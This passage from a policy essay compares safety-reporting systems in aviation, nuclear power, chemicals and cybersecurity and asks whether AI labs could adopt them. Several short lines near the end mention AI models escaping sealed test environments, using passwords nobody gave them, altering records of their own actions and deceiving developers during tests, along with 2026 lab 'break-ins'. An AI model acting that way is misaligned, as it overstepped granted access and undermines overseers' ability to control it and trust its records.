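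In 2001, Denmark's parliament unanimously made it illegal not to report an aviation occurrence and illegal for the aviation authority to disclose a report. It also barred prosecutions based on what people had reported. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records that flight reports rose by more than 75%. Air traffic controllers also began reporting a type of event that the authority had rarely heard about. The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002 and about 3,700 a year after that.

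The fall in reports after 1997 supports the Forum's view, since people did stop talking once it became risky. But the risk they feared was publicity, and reports rose again under a law that made reporting compulsory. The duty even covered near misses, which the Forum would leave to voluntary channels. It was also very broad, requiring people to report any "irregular circumstance" that might have affected flight safety. A vague threshold seems to do less harm when nobody will punish the people who report.

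The 75% rise may be less impressive than it sounds, because Denmark doesn't say which year it used for comparison. If it measured from the low point of 1998, reports would still be about an eighth below their 1996 level after the increase. Parliament introduced the duty, the secrecy and the immunity together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The figures also come from the authority that designed the system.

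More reports are useful only if someone studies them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters there but did not analyse them properly or act in time. The Washington Examiner's report on the inquiry, *NTSB*, adds that the FAA mostly examined these events one at a time, to see whether someone had broken a rule. Although staff had legal protection, an investigator said that they feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports that made their facility look bad.

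### Inspectors from other power stations

In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and misled the operators. A similar valve had done the same eighteen months earlier at a plant in Ohio, where the operators recovered in time, but nobody clearly warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

The utilities then created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American utility with a nuclear plant is now a member, as E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports. INPO's inspection teams, which include staff from other utilities, compare each plant with the best practice in the industry, a higher standard than the law sets. Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called this process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

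INPO's reports are confidential, so plant staff can speak fairly freely, but the reports still have consequences. According to slides from the think tank CSIS, INPO takes its complaints up through a company's management to its board. This pressure can lead a company to replace executives or shut down a plant. INPO's grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. In a talk at Stanford's CISAC, former INPO head James Ellis listed the grades and insurance rates among the sources of INPO's strength, along with the involvement of chief executives, its exclusive focus on safety, and its independence from its members and the regulator.

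That independence has limits. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes an INPO board of twelve chief executives and two presidents from member utilities. According to the CSIS slides, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and it gained more authority after senior executives reviewed its work.

Utilities must also notify the NRC of listed events within hours and usually follow up in writing within 60 days, and the NRC publishes these reports. This has not stopped utilities from opening their plants to INPO. INPO's inspectors see how people work when nothing has gone wrong, which the public reports on particular events don't cover.

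The regulator also makes INPO harder to ignore. INPO spent years criticising the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its managers were to blame, and the top executives soon left.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, considers the nuclear industry's self-regulation a surprising success. E&E News notes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. INPO can't be given sole credit for that, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and serious accidents were already rare. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman said the new body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal,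 2010).

### Chemical companies without inspectors

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and relations with neighbours. Every member had to sign up, but the association didn't send inspectors and had no effective way to punish a company that ignored the codes.

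Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). A separate law required plants to publish how much of each toxic chemical they released, so King and Lenox could compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Members' plants were dirtier to begin with and improved more slowly than non-members' plants. King and Lenox suspected that some companies had joined to benefit from the programme's reputation, and concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

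Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar conclusion by different methods in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013). They estimated that taking part in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. But in a companion paper, they found that taking part reduced accidents. A company gains more from preventing an explosion at its own plant than from emitting less of a chemical that harms people downwind, so advice from other members may be enough to reduce accidents but not pollution. AI labs might likewise adopt one another's methods for keeping agents from deleting files more readily than methods that protect only outsiders.

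In the 2000s the association began to require outside auditors to certify members' management systems. King and Lenox's data end too early to show whether this helped. The audits made it harder for a company to sign the codes and do nothing. But the auditors checked procedures, and a company with good procedures can still pollute.

Without the compulsory figures, the association could have cited its codes as proof of progress, and nobody could have contradicted it. A reporting duty can therefore support a voluntary programme by exposing members that contribute nothing.

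### Legal protection without a duty to share

Cybersecurity has relied more on removing legal obstacles to sharing. Since the late 1990s, banks, electricity companies and other industries have set up information sharing and analysis centres. A bank that notices an attack can send its centre the attacker's internet address or a sample of the malicious software. The centre removes the bank's name if asked and passes the details to other members, who can block the same attacker.

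Congress's antitrust exemption for cybersecurity is part of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share cybersecurity information with each other or with the government. According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, the Act also limits public disclosure and regulatory use of the shared information, and lets companies keep legal privilege over it. These provisions address most of the Forum's fears, but the Act doesn't oblige anyone to share.

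Companies and agencies have contributed unevenly to the government's automated exchange. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* reports that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the threat indicators they shared fell by 93%. Most of that drop came from one federal agency, which left over security concerns. The number of indicators then rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but one private company supplied over four-fifths of them.

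The number of indicators is a poor measure of usefulness, since one good warning can be more useful than a million internet addresses. Companies also exchange a lot through their industry centres, which these figures leave out. Still, the figures suggest that immunity makes sharing safer for companies that already want to share but doesn't give others a reason to start.

Lapses in the Act also give some evidence of how much the protection matters. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods and let it lapse again. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* had warned that companies' ability to exchange information might collapse without it. But Michael Daniel, who runs a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*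 (2026) that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have deterred newcomers. A permanent expiry could do more damage, because the lapses were short and companies had reason to expect a renewal.

The Act is due to expire again on 11 December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups have asked Congress to renew it for ten years in the annual defence bill. Only the House version of the bill includes that renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't support a long renewal without new limits on how officials deal with social media companies. A similarly unrelated dispute could hold up the renewal of an AI law with an expiry date.

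### What lets duties and sharing coexist

| | What the law requires | What the industry runs or people volunteer | Protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American aviation | Immediate notice of accidents and listed incidents | Reports to NASA | Anonymity, and usually no penalty for honest mistakes | Over 10,000 voluntary reports a month |
| Danish aviation | Reports of anything that may affect flight safety | Nothing separate | Secrecy and no prosecution | Over 75% more flight reports |
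| Nuclear power | Public reports of listed events | INPO inspections | Confidential grades | Every utility takes part |
| Chemicals | Public figures on toxic releases | Responsible Care | None needed, as members disclosed little | Members' pollution fell more slowly |
| Cybersecurity | Nothing under the 2015 Act | Sharing centres and a federal exchange | Immunity from lawsuits, and limits on regulators' use | A few contributors supply most of the data |

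The Forum is right that people share less when a regulator or a newspaper can use what they say against them, but a duty to report doesn't have to create that risk. American aviation avoids it by sending voluntary reports to NASA instead of the regulator, and Denmark avoids it by forbidding its aviation authority to prosecute people based on their reports.

Immunity has to be limited, or people can use it to escape punishment for recklessness. The FAA's conditions cover honest mistakes and exclude crimes and accidents. The ten-day deadline can run from when a person should have known about a violation, so people don't gain by avoiding finding out. A similar rule for AI labs would remove a lawyer's reason for telling a lab not to search its records.

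Companies keep quiet partly because they fear punishment, but many would also rather receive information than supply it. Inspection or public data matters because it can show which companies do this. INPO's inspectors can see which plants hold back, but nobody checked companies under Responsible Care, and the cybersecurity Act leaves companies free to receive more information than they share.

### Can AI labs copy these systems?

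AI failures are harder to define than air accidents, but the aviation list offers a starting point. It includes some events regardless of harm, so an airline must report the loss of its cockpit displays even if the plane lands safely. AI laws could similarly require a lab to report whenever a model gets out of a sealed test environment, uses a password nobody gave it, or alters the records of its own actions. Such a list would have covered OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins in 2026, whatever damage they did.

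The list would need frequent changes. Officials have amended the aviation list four times since 1988, and new kinds of failure appear much faster in AI models than in aircraft. A lab may also run so many tests that it records thousands of small escapes. It would make sense to let labs report these together, grouped by cause, and to require immediate notice only for those that reach a real organisation's systems.

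The small number of labs is a bigger obstacle. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of thousands, but rivals could often guess which lab a report came from. A reporting system for AI labs would therefore have to rely less on anonymity and more on immunity, which can't protect a lab from embarrassment or losing customers.

The FAA's five-year rule would also work badly for labs. A company running millions of automated tests probably can't hope to go five years without a violation, as a pilot can. After its first violation, it would lose its protection and a good reason to report the next one. A better rule might withdraw immunity only when a lab repeats a failure it has already reported and hasn't fixed.

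In aviation, reports usually come from individuals. AI researchers could have a similar channel, so that an engineer could report a near miss to a neutral body even if her managers didn't want her to. She would need protection from her employer more than from the regulator. California's whistleblower protections would rarely help her, because most near misses are neither violations nor specific dangers of catastrophe.

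None of these reporting systems does much to spread safety techniques, because a report mainly describes a failure. INPO comes closer, since an inspector who has seen a better method at one plant can recommend it at the next. But most American utilities were regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so an engineer visiting from another utility did not work for a competitor. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic, by contrast, could learn a lot about its next model. Labs would therefore need inspectors who work for none of them, perhaps the outside auditors that the signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire.

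Insurance could give such inspectors some of INPO's power. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout raised the idea of compulsory mutual insurance, limited to the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He expects labs won't set this up themselves. He would also bar a lab from using an insurer it alone owns, since that would amount to insuring itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea. The insurer would struggle to price disasters that have never happened.

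### Proposals for an AI sharing centre

In July 2025 the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The centre would share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. It would resemble existing cybersecurity centres, and the labs would be only one of many sources.

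*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with more than twenty leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society, and on a workshop held to rank possible projects. A trusted system for labs, other companies and governments to share threat information, incident reports and security lessons ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI, and sixth for value for money. The ranking shows that informed people want such a system, but not that labs would use it. Several of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from some of its recommendations.

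MITRE, a nonprofit that also runs a data-sharing programme for American aviation, started a smaller scheme for AI incidents in 2024. Companies report attacks on their AI systems or failures in them, and members receive anonymised versions of the reports. The Frontier Model Forum could become a different kind of sharing centre. Besides admitting more developers, it wants to explore sharing with governments and to host safety tools that non-members could use.

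A new centre could begin under the 2015 Act if Congress extends it. Daniel thinks the Act's definitions already cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would add terms such as distillation attacks. The Act protects information about threats to computer systems, so it suits cases like a stolen password or a jailbreak used by hackers. It fits less well when a model deceives its developer during a test and there is no attacker. The bill from Senators Schiff and Banks would cover some of those cases. Without that protection or something like it, AI labs' lawyers would not let them describe their own models' failures to a centre.
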